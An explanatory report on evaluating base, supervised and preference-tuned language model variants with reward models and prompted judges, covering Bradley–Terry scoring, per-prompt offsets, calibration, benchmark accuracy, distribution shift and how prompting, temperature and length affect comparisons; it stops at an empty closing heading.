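# Comparing Language Model Variants with Reward Models: Score Distributions and Judge Bias

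## The models, the judge and the comparison

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, each of which produces a working model: a base model that has only learned to predict text, a supervised model that has also learned to imitate example answers, and then one or more models tuned on preferences or rewards. Models trained from the same base are variants of one another. One quick way to compare them is to give every variant the same prompts and score the replies with a reward model, another neural network trained on choices between answers. This method has two weaknesses, which are that the score is a learned guess at what people prefer and that the reward model is often closely related to the models it scores.

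### What each training stage does

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) briefly introduces the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each next token of an enormous body of text. *Lecture 1*, an overview lecture that accompanies the book, puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens. The resulting model continues text and doesn't reliably stop once it has answered a question. In one of Lambert's examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a convention on plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began.

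Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the training objective but changes the text to prompts followed by good answers. The model learns the format, in which a question gets a reply and the reply ends. A supervised model might complete the line about 2006 with "George W. Bush." and stop. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. Hired labellers wrote the answers. Recipes have grown a great deal since, and *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, lists 9.01 million samples for the same stage.

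Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. Labellers say which of several answers they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model thus learns what to avoid, which imitation alone does not teach. In Lambert's example, the fully trained assistant is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same Llama base. It replies in two sentences, one saying that Bush was president and the other giving the dates of his two terms. Tülu went through several stages of training after pretraining, so the reply shows their combined effect.

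An older example isolates the effect of reinforcement tuning on a supervised model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had both kinds of model summarise a Reddit post by a nervous 20-year-old about to go on a first date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions a date with a girl, the beach, and the question of what to bring. The reinforcement-tuned model's summary adds that this is the writer's first ever date, that it is tomorrow, that the pair will cycle there and that the writer is nervous. Both summaries are fluent, but the second covers more of the post, and coverage was the dimension on which the study's labellers saw the largest improvement.

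Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of data as RLHF, pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Since the data reflect the same preferences, a DPO model's reply to the line about 2006 would probably look much like Tülu's.

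Current pipelines have more than the original three stages. *Rufus-Air* has eight: SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages of training with tools, and finally RLHF for open-ended quality that no program can check. Several of the earlier stages use what Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check of the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A "reinforcement-tuned" model may therefore never have been trained with a learned reward model. Labels in published comparisons can be even less specific. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 released models, with one base, one supervised and one "aligned" model from each of seven families. "Aligned" means DPO for some families and reinforcement learning for at least one other.

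Studies of this kind rely on models with public weights because they need a base model for comparison. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a company that sells access only to its finished assistant doesn't offer one. That study uses three open series, two from Tülu 3 and one from OLMo 2, each with a base, supervised, DPO and reinforcement-tuned model.

### How a reward model works

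A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model, most often the supervised one. A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The builder replaces that layer with a small one that turns the state at the end of the answer into a single number. The new layer starts from random values, so the number is meaningless before training.

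Training gives it meaning. Each training example holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The network scores both answers, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons converts the two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a predicted probability that people prefer answer 1:

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score gap, usually written σ(r₁ − r₂). The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice people really made:

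loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 1, the predicted preference is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores together and eventually reversed their order. A gap of 0 gives a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result as 2 and 1, so preference training cannot determine an amount that is added to every answer to one prompt (a prompt offset). Stiennon and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

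Labellers often rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert explains that the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent. The developers fixed this by keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch and averaging them.

The same loss also explains DPO. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out the score that a DPO model implicitly assigns to answer y for prompt x:

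r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. The formula then needs only β and probabilities that the two language models can compute, and DPO uses it for training. A DPO model can therefore also serve as a reward model if its starting model is available.

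Some reward models are built for narrower tasks, such as estimating whether a solution will turn out correct (outcome reward models) or grading each step of the reasoning (process reward models). From here on, "reward model" means the ordinary kind, which gives one score to a whole answer.

### Prompted judges

A general language model can also do the scoring if instructed to, which is usually called LLM-as-a-judge. The instructions in a widely copied version, which Lambert reproduces from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, are to act as an impartial judge, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and a few other qualities, and disregard the order and length of the answers. The model then receives a question with two answers, writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie.

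A prompted judge differs from a reward model in practical ways. A reward model has learned one fixed standard from its preference data and returns only a number on a continuous scale. A prompted judge takes its standard partly from its instructions, so rewording the prompt can change its verdicts. It returns a choice or a coarse grade, along with its stated reasons. If the judge samples its text at random, the same answer can get different verdicts on different runs, so evaluators often turn the randomness off.

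Reward models and prompted language models both count as judges here because both estimate how good a generated text is. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that this is true of reward models and automatic evaluation metrics in general, including prompted judges. Developers use reward models to improve a model and metrics to measure how good it has become. The two research fields rarely cite each other (citations between them made up under 10% in Gehrmann's count), and they have separately run into the same problems, such as judges that rely on surface features. Many developers now use a prompted judge to pick the winners in the preference data used to train reward models, so a reward model may have learned a language model's preferences rather than people's.

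### The comparison, step by step

1. Fix the prompts. Every variant answers the same set, and the set should be new to all of them. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training data also supplied test prompts.
2. Sample answers from each variant, preferably several per prompt, with the same length limit and the same degree of randomness. Base models need some help here because they do not know the question-and-answer format, and evaluators commonly put a few worked examples in front of the prompt. The choice matters. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% once GPT-3 had examples to follow.
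3. Score every answer with the judge. With M prompts and N answers to each, this gives a table of M rows and N columns for every variant.
4. Summarise the tables. The average is the usual summary, though the whole spread of scores (the reward distribution) is there for the taking.
5. Infer. One inference is statistical: would the difference hold up on fresh prompts and fresh samples? The other concerns the judge, and whether a higher score from it means a better answer. More data helps with the statistical inference and does nothing for the other.

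### Best-of-n, KL divergence, win rate and Elo

Best-of-n means drawing n answers to a prompt and keeping the one that the judge scores highest, which leaves the model unchanged. Lambert gives a table of scores for five prompts with four answers each. The twenty scores average 0.51, while the best score for each prompt averages 0.76. Selection alone can thus raise a variant's average score by about half, so researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for reinforcement learning.

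The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a tuned model has moved from its starting model. Draw answers from the tuned model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each one has become, and average:

KL = average over y drawn from π of ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The KL divergence between identical models is 0. RLHF normally penalizes the model for diverging from the original. Stiennon and colleagues set the reward for an answer to the judge's score minus β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original, so an answer that training has made ten times likelier loses 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing to a single kind of answer. It also keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some basis. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the original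 model, at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four answers. Evaluators can therefore plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same KL axis and compare how much each raises the score for a given divergence.

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to an opponent's. The opponent may be another variant, a fixed reference model or a person. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries as the opponent. People preferred the summaries of a reinforcement-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. When the judge is a reward model, the answer with the higher score wins, and the size of the gap doesn't affect the win rate.

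Human-vote leaderboards extend this to many models at once. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are a common way to turn these votes into a ranking. In the classic procedure, each result moves points from the loser to the winner, and an upset moves more. If model A's rating exceeds model B's by d points, the expected chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points means about 64%. This formula is the Bradley–Terry curve in other units, with a reward gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 Elo points. Unlike a reward score, which applies to a single answer, an Elo rating reflects a model's average performance over whatever visitors asked.

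### How a judge and a model come to share training

Arena's voters have no part in a model's ancestry. A reward model or a prompted judge may well have one, and there are three ways it can happen:

- The model was trained against the judge. Reinforcement learning raised this very judge's scores, so the judge is now marking answers that training shaped to please it.
- The judge and the model descend from one pretrained model. They began with the same weights and so may share blind spots, even if neither has met the other since.
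- The model learned from data that the judge, or a relative of the judge, wrote. The makers of early open chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA with a good deal of synthetic text in order to get behaviour like ChatGPT's. An OpenAI model that graded them afterwards was grading imitations of its own family's writing.

A judge and a model it scores can be related in more than one of these ways. Stiennon and colleagues started both their reward model and their reinforcement-tuned model from the supervised model, then trained the tuned model against the reward model. This is normal practice in RLHF, so anyone who reuses the training reward model to compare the finished variants has a judge that shares a starting point with the tuned model and was also used to train it.

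Tracing a model's parent and training data takes some work. *Coopshift* documents that the parent of the InternLM2 supervised model is InternLM2-Base. The released InternLM2-7B looks like the obvious parent, but it is a separate branch with extra pretraining. Data are harder to trace than weights. *Rufus-Air* takes every prompt and response in its supervised stage from 17 public datasets, as distributed, so an evaluator who wants to know whether models related to the judge wrote any of them has to check each dataset.

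## What a reward score measures

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, such as 2.3. This score can't be meaningfully compared with the scores of answers to other prompts, because preference training doesn't determine the prompt offset, which is the constant added to the score of every answer to the same prompt.

### Scores have no common zero

Take any reward model r and make a second one by adding an amount c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The amount may differ from prompt to prompt. The second model predicts that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

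σ([r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The offset cancels because both answers in a training pair belong to the same prompt. The two reward models therefore have the same loss on every preference dataset, and collecting more data can't separate them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, groups such reward functions into equivalence classes and proves that the choice within a class doesn't change the outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty either. This training compares answers to the same prompt, so adding the same bonus to all of them has no effect. Developers can therefore run all of RLHF without choosing a zero point for the scores. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the zero level as "arbitrary for each prompt".

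A trained network outputs a definite reward level for each prompt. That level depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and how the network generalises from other prompts, and preference labels provide no check on it.

Suppose model A scores 2 on one prompt and 0 on another, while model B scores 1 on both. An equally valid version of the same reward model adds 5 to the score of every answer to the second prompt. Model A now scores 2 and 5, and model B scores 1 and 6, so B's scores vary more than A's, when before they varied less.

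| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original scores | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B, original scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model A, 5 added on prompt 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Model B, 5 added on prompt 2 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |

A and B have the same mean score in both versions. But B has the higher minimum score in the original version, and A has it in the shifted one. B also has the smaller spread in the original version, where its scores are identical, but the larger spread in the shifted one, where its scores are 5 points apart and A's are 3 points apart. The answers are the same in both versions, and no amount of preference data could show which version is right.

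Each prompt's offset does not affect the difference between two variants' mean scores, because it enters both averages and cancels in the subtraction. This holds only if both variants answer the same prompts and each prompt has the same weight in both averages. If an evaluator discards some of a base model's answers because they ran past the length limit, the offsets of those prompts remain in the other variant's average and distort the comparison. The offsets also do not affect win rates, the gain from best-of-n, or the spread among several answers to one prompt, since all of these compare scores within a prompt.

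A histogram that pools a variant's scores across prompts reflects the prompts' offsets as well as the quality of the responses. If A beats B by exactly 1 point on each of a hundred prompts, and the offsets range evenly from 0 to 20, the two histograms almost coincide even though A won every time. Quantiles and tails of the pooled scores have the same problem. An evaluator who concludes from the bottom 5% of pooled scores that the reinforcement-tuned model gives fewer terrible answers may only have found the prompts with the lowest offsets.

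### What fixes the scale

Multiplying scores is another matter. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

r₁ − r₂ = ln [P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that people prefer answer 1. The gap is thus the natural logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1, and a gap of 2.3 means 10 to 1. Doubling all the scores would turn a predicted preference of 73% into 88%, which real choices can contradict, so in principle the data determine the unit.

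The gap between two answers' scores reflects the odds that a labeller picks one over the other, not how much better it is. If two answers are identical except for a typo and everyone picks the clean one, the gap should be very large. If two answers take opposite approaches and split readers evenly, it should be zero, however strongly each reader prefers one. Labellers often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. If every pair of answers divided people in the same proportion, that would correspond to a split of roughly 75 to 25 and a gap of about 1.1. The paper proposes a reward model that generates many scores for a single answer, with several peaks in their distribution where people disagree. That distribution describes disagreement over one answer, whereas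 a reward distribution in this report describes the scores of many answers.

The unit is less stable than the formula suggests. When the labels for some kind of pair all agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so no finite gap minimizes it. The final scale then depends on how long the developer trained the model and what limited the size of the weights. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) warn that score ranges can differ widely between reward models. Before comparing several reward models on the same answers, they converted each model's scores into ranks within each prompt.

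### Why the odds can be wrong

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what people choose. Among the pairs where it predicts 80%, people should pick the favoured answer 80% of the time. Evaluators usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since multiplying every score by ten preserves every ranking but pushes nearly all the probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

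In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on four-answer questions from RewardBench 2 and converted the scores into probabilities that each answer was the best. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in those last two areas can make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness there.

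A reward model can be miscalibrated because it was trained for too long or because its labels didn't come from people. The Tülu preference mix, which Malik and colleagues used to train many of their reward models, contains about 270,000 choices made by GPT-4o. A reward model that reproduced those choices perfectly would be calibrated to GPT-4o rather than to people.

There may also be no set of scores that fits the comparisons. Suppose labellers prefer A to B and B to C, each with log-odds of 1. A's score must then be 2 higher than C's, which predicts that 88% of labellers prefer A to C. If only 62% do, no three scores can reproduce all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that single scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Labellers who notice different things in different pairs will generally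 violate this condition. Training still produces a reward model, but its scores are a compromise that can reverse the ranking people would reach on careful reflection.

### Centring and standardising

Statisticians who use the Bradley–Terry model fix the free constant by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all the scores to sum to zero. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that one such constraint is enough only if the comparisons connect every item to every other, directly or through intermediaries. Chess players are connected through shared opponents, but nobody compares answers to different prompts, so the answers to each prompt form a separate group that needs its own constraint. The shift that gave Stiennon's reference summaries an average score of 0 was a single constant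 for the whole reward model, so it left the offsets between prompts in place.

Some developers centre scores during training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a reward-centring term with a weight of 0.01. Such a term usually penalises the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair, which draws them to opposite sides of zero. For data that contain only preferences, Wang and colleagues train the network on target scores that are symmetric around zero and always 1 apart, so they choose the unit as well as the zero. Zero then marks the midpoint between two answers in the dataset, which may both have been excellent for one prompt and both poor for another.

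A DPO model's implicit score has a more clearly defined zero. With the prompt term dropped, the score is 0 for any answer whose probability training did not change. The score measures change from the starting model, so a good answer that was already likely before DPO may score close to 0.

An evaluator who has only the finished scores can centre them by subtracting, for each prompt, the mean score of all the variants' answers. In the example above, both versions of the reward model then give A scores of 0.5 and −0.5 and B scores of −0.5 and 0.5, so the worst score no longer depends on the offset. The mean must include every variant, because centring each variant on its own mean would erase the difference under study.

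A centred score depends on the other answers in the comparison, so adding a very weak base model raises the other variants' scores. Centring also removes the difference between a prompt on which every variant failed and one on which every variant did well. Later processing cannot recover this difference from preference-trained scores, because the training never tied them to an absolute level.

Standardising also divides by the standard deviation. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by one overall standard deviation is harmless and brings two reward models onto similar ranges, though it doesn't remove offsets. Dividing within each prompt is riskier. With one answer from each of two variants, scores of 2.0 and 2.1 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 2 and 9. This discards the log-odds, so a near-tie counts as much as a large win. It can even change which variant wins. If A leads by 3 points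 on one prompt and trails by 1 point on two others, A is ahead on the raw mean but behind after standardising. Evaluators can also replace a score with its position among a reference model's scores for the same prompt (a reference quantile), which removes both the offset and the unit.

### How often the ranking is right

Reward scores are of little use if the reward model ranks worse answers above better ones. RewardBench 2 tests for this on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of them right, and gets a point if the right one scores highest. Random guessing would get 25%, compared with 50% on a test that uses pairs. Picking the right answer from four is also harder than picking it from two. A reward model that ranked the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, with independent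 errors, would pick the right answer out of four only 73% of the time.

The questions fall into six domains, and Malik and colleagues used a different method to establish the right answers in each:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model notices errors of fact. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- Precise instruction following (160) adds a constraint such as avoiding the letter u, which a program can check. All four answers come from the same model, so that general quality doesn't decide the matter.
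- Mathematics (183) uses majority votes over sampled solutions, followed by a manual check of every item.
- Safety (450) asks when a model should refuse, with rubrics and human checks.
- Focus (495) pairs a normal answer with three that respond to a slightly altered question.
- Ties (102) has many right answers and works differently from the rest.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. The table below gives leading results from 2025. The top row comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on a large, heavily filtered preference dataset. The other rows come from Malik and colleagues.

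| Judge | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, larger training set | 86.5 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit 72B (language model as judge) | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted judge) | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
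| INF-ORM 70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

Accuracy varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The best reward model almost never misses an off-topic answer, but it picks the wrong answer about a third of the time when the task is to judge whether a precise instruction was followed. Judges that write out explicit criteria have since improved on this. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9 on precise instructions for such a judge, against 64.1 for the Skywork model it used as a baseline. On safety, however, the judge scored 72.4 and the Skywork model 96.7. A comparison of variants should therefore use a judge that is good at whatever the prompts test, which may not be the one with the highest average.

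The test may also slightly overstate how accurate reward models are. For factuality, Malik and colleagues tried both spontaneous mistakes and mistakes they had instructed a model to insert. The spontaneous ones, which are the kind that variants make in a real comparison, were harder for reward models to catch. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier benchmark that uses only spontaneous mistakes. It samples 32 answers per prompt from one model at a time and tests whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones. The best reward model of 2024 scored 69% on pairs, where guessing gets 50%, and only 59% on graduate-level science questions. By July 2025 the best Skywork model had reached 87.2% on this part of the benchmark.

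Accuracy does carry over to some practical uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the average result correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. (The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning, where lineage mattered.)

### Equally good answers

The Ties questions are the most relevant to score distributions. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A good judge should score all seven about equally and well above any wrong answer. Malik and colleagues combine two criteria. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong must exceed the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

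A judge that scores red 3.0, green 2.8, blue 2.5 and brown 1.0 passes, since the right answers span 0.5 points and the lowest of them beats brown by 1.5. If red scored 6.0 instead, brown would still rank last, but the judge would favour red over blue (by 3.5 points) more strongly than blue over brown (by 1.5). A variant that always answered "red" would then score well above one that varied among the right answers, though both would be equally correct. Further training often narrows the range of a model's answers, so a judge with arbitrary preferences among right answers can produce score differences between variants that look like differences in quality.

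Small reward models are especially prone to this. The Skywork family's 0.6-billion-parameter version scores 84.4 on Safety but 34.0 on Ties. Training a judge to be more decisive can also worsen the problem. *BiArbiter* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter judge scores 78.81 on Ties, compared with 87.18 for its frozen base model, and links the drop to training that sharpened the margins between answers.

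### Answers unlike the training data

A reward model's benchmark score applies to answers like those in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues list only models with instruction or preference training as sources for the five domains other than Ties. Frick and colleagues chose models that had been through RLHF for their human-preference data because they expected them to be harder to judge. Neither benchmark shows how well a reward model scores raw base-model text, which it must do when a comparison includes the base model.

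*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the training data contained. Two reward models trained on the same people's preferences, one on polished answers and the other on rough ones, could therefore disagree about the same pair of answers even with unlimited data.

In an early experiment, reported in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy a reward model can lose under distribution shift. They used a small open reward model and Stiennon and colleagues' English summary comparisons, translating the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

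| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Posts (the prompts) | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries (the answers) | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers reduced the reward model's accuracy by nearly 7 points, while unfamiliar prompts had little effect. This is a concern when comparing variants, because the prompts stay the same and the answers change.

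LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the answers at random. When the changes were light, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When they were heavy, its confidence fell sharply too, and it ended up better calibrated than on untouched text. Base-model answers are mostly fluent, so they probably resemble the lightly changed answers, on which a judge makes more errors but its scores barely reflect this. This is an extrapolation. LeVine and colleagues stress that random word changes don't represent any real-world shift, and their reward model is old and small by current standards.

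One method tries to detect unfamiliar answers from their reward scores by computing −ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂) for each pair. It had modest success, with an area under the ROC curve of 73% for translated summaries, where 50% is chance. However, adding 5 to both scores lowers the result by 5. The detector therefore depends on the absolute level of the scores, which preference training does not fix, so it may work for one reward model and fail for another with identical preferences.

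Later studies cover more kinds of shift. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) separates changes of wording, such as paraphrase and translation, from changes of subject, such as moving from chat to mathematics or code. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference datasets they weren't trained on and finds that they perform worse. The datasets differ in length, subject and what the annotators were told to value, so the study can't attribute the drop to any one of these differences. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses open-ended prompts, with answers from a varied set of models, and selects the cases on which reward models disagree most. The resulting ranking of reward models differs significantly from those on earlier benchmarks.

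Raw base-model text combines several of these shifts. In Lambert's example, the Llama base model named the right president and then continued with text about plant breeders' rights. An ordinary reward model computes its score at the end of the text, after this digression, and its training pairs may not have included anything similar. A low score could accurately reflect a useless reply, or it could be close to arbitrary. The digression also makes the answer longer, which introduces length bias, a problem that has its own corrections. When a supervised model scores several points higher than its base, some of the gap may therefore exist only because the supervised model learned to stop after answering.

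The direction of the error is hard to predict, so it needs checking in each case. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to watch for disagreement between judges and for high scores with little independent support. For a comparison that includes a base model, the most direct check is to have people label a few hundred pairs that contain base-model answers, then measure the judge's accuracy and calibration on those pairs alone.

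## What comparisons of base, supervised and reinforcement-tuned models have found

In most comparisons, people and judges prefer supervised models to base models, and models with further preference training to supervised ones. The size of the gaps is less certain, partly because a base model's score depends heavily on how the evaluator prompts it and where the reply gets cut off.

### Prompting a base model

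Tuned models come with a chat template, a fixed format that uses special markers to separate the user's message from the reply. Base models have no such format, so the evaluator must choose one. Given only the question, a base model may answer it or continue it as if it were the opening of a web page. Using the tuned model's template gives every variant the same input, but the markers may not have appeared in the base model's training data. Adding worked examples to the prompt shows the base model what a reply looks like, but also gives it help that the other variants don't get.

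*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares how five base models perform when given bare questions and when given worked examples. The scores below are pass@20, the percentage of questions that a model got right at least once in 20 attempts. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedCalc contains medical calculations.

| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, examples |
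|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 83.3 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 93.3 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | 52.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 79.1 |

The paper concludes that worked examples help base models, but in its results five scores rose and five fell. With the examples, Llama-3B scored 17 points higher on GSM8K and 16 points lower on MedCalc. The model's weights were the same throughout, so neither change reflects a change in ability.

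Examples can also make a base model's answers more accurate without reliably changing their format. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B base model by 20 to 54 percentage points, which closed much of the gap to the instruction-tuned version. But at most 22% of the base model's answers used the numbered reasoning steps that the study needed. A program that checks final answers would give the two models fairly similar scores, while a reward model that had learned to favour tidy assistant replies might still score them very differently.

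Testing each model in the same prompt formats helps separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests each base model and its tuned partner both on plain text and in the tuned model's chat template, then tries 14 further wordings. A gap between the two models that appears in both formats is more likely to come from the weights.

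Before comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues looked for a good way to prompt GPT-3. Two of them each spent an hour looking for text to put in front of the question, and the team used the text that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. They also ran the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. InstructGPT's smaller lead over GPT-3 prompted with examples is therefore a better estimate of what training added than its lead over plain GPT-3.

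Prompting can raise the reward scores of tuned models too. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open models, reports that adding a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" raised a model's scores from the safety reward model. An instruction tailored to the type of risk raised them further. The effect of a system prompt that only one variant receives can therefore be mistaken for an effect of training.

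### Stopping, temperature and length

When its prompt contains worked examples, a base model tends to answer the question, then write another question and answer that too. Evaluators usually cut the output where the invented question begins, so the judge doesn't score the whole output as one reply.

A token limit can cut a response off in the middle of a sentence. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) limited every variant to 50 tokens, which is too few to finish many useful answers. Some of the base model's replies were empty or irrelevant, and Pant believes these distorted its scores.

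Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, needed answers of equal length to measure diversity, so they cut all the variants' answers to a given prompt to the same number of bytes. They dropped any prompt where this left fewer than 50 bytes, which removed 111 of 300 prompts. The variants were still compared on the same prompts, but the comparison no longer covered questions that invite a very short reply.

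Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1 have about 91% and 9% at 0.6, and at 0 the sampler always picks the more likely token. A low temperature makes a base model less likely to produce unusual continuations, which usually helps when the judge is given only one answer and hurts when the evaluator wants variety.

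The best temperature differs between variants, so using the same one for all of them doesn't make a comparison fair. For the reinforcement-tuned Llama 2, the top-scoring answer among 10 to 100 samples scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used 0.6 for all their models, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. They therefore probably underestimate how much training reduces diversity.

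Judges often reward length. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Their tuned models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between the larger reinforcement-tuned model and its supervised counterpart. A judge that rewards length gives a base model a lower score for stopping early and may give it a higher one for rambling.

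### The early comparisons

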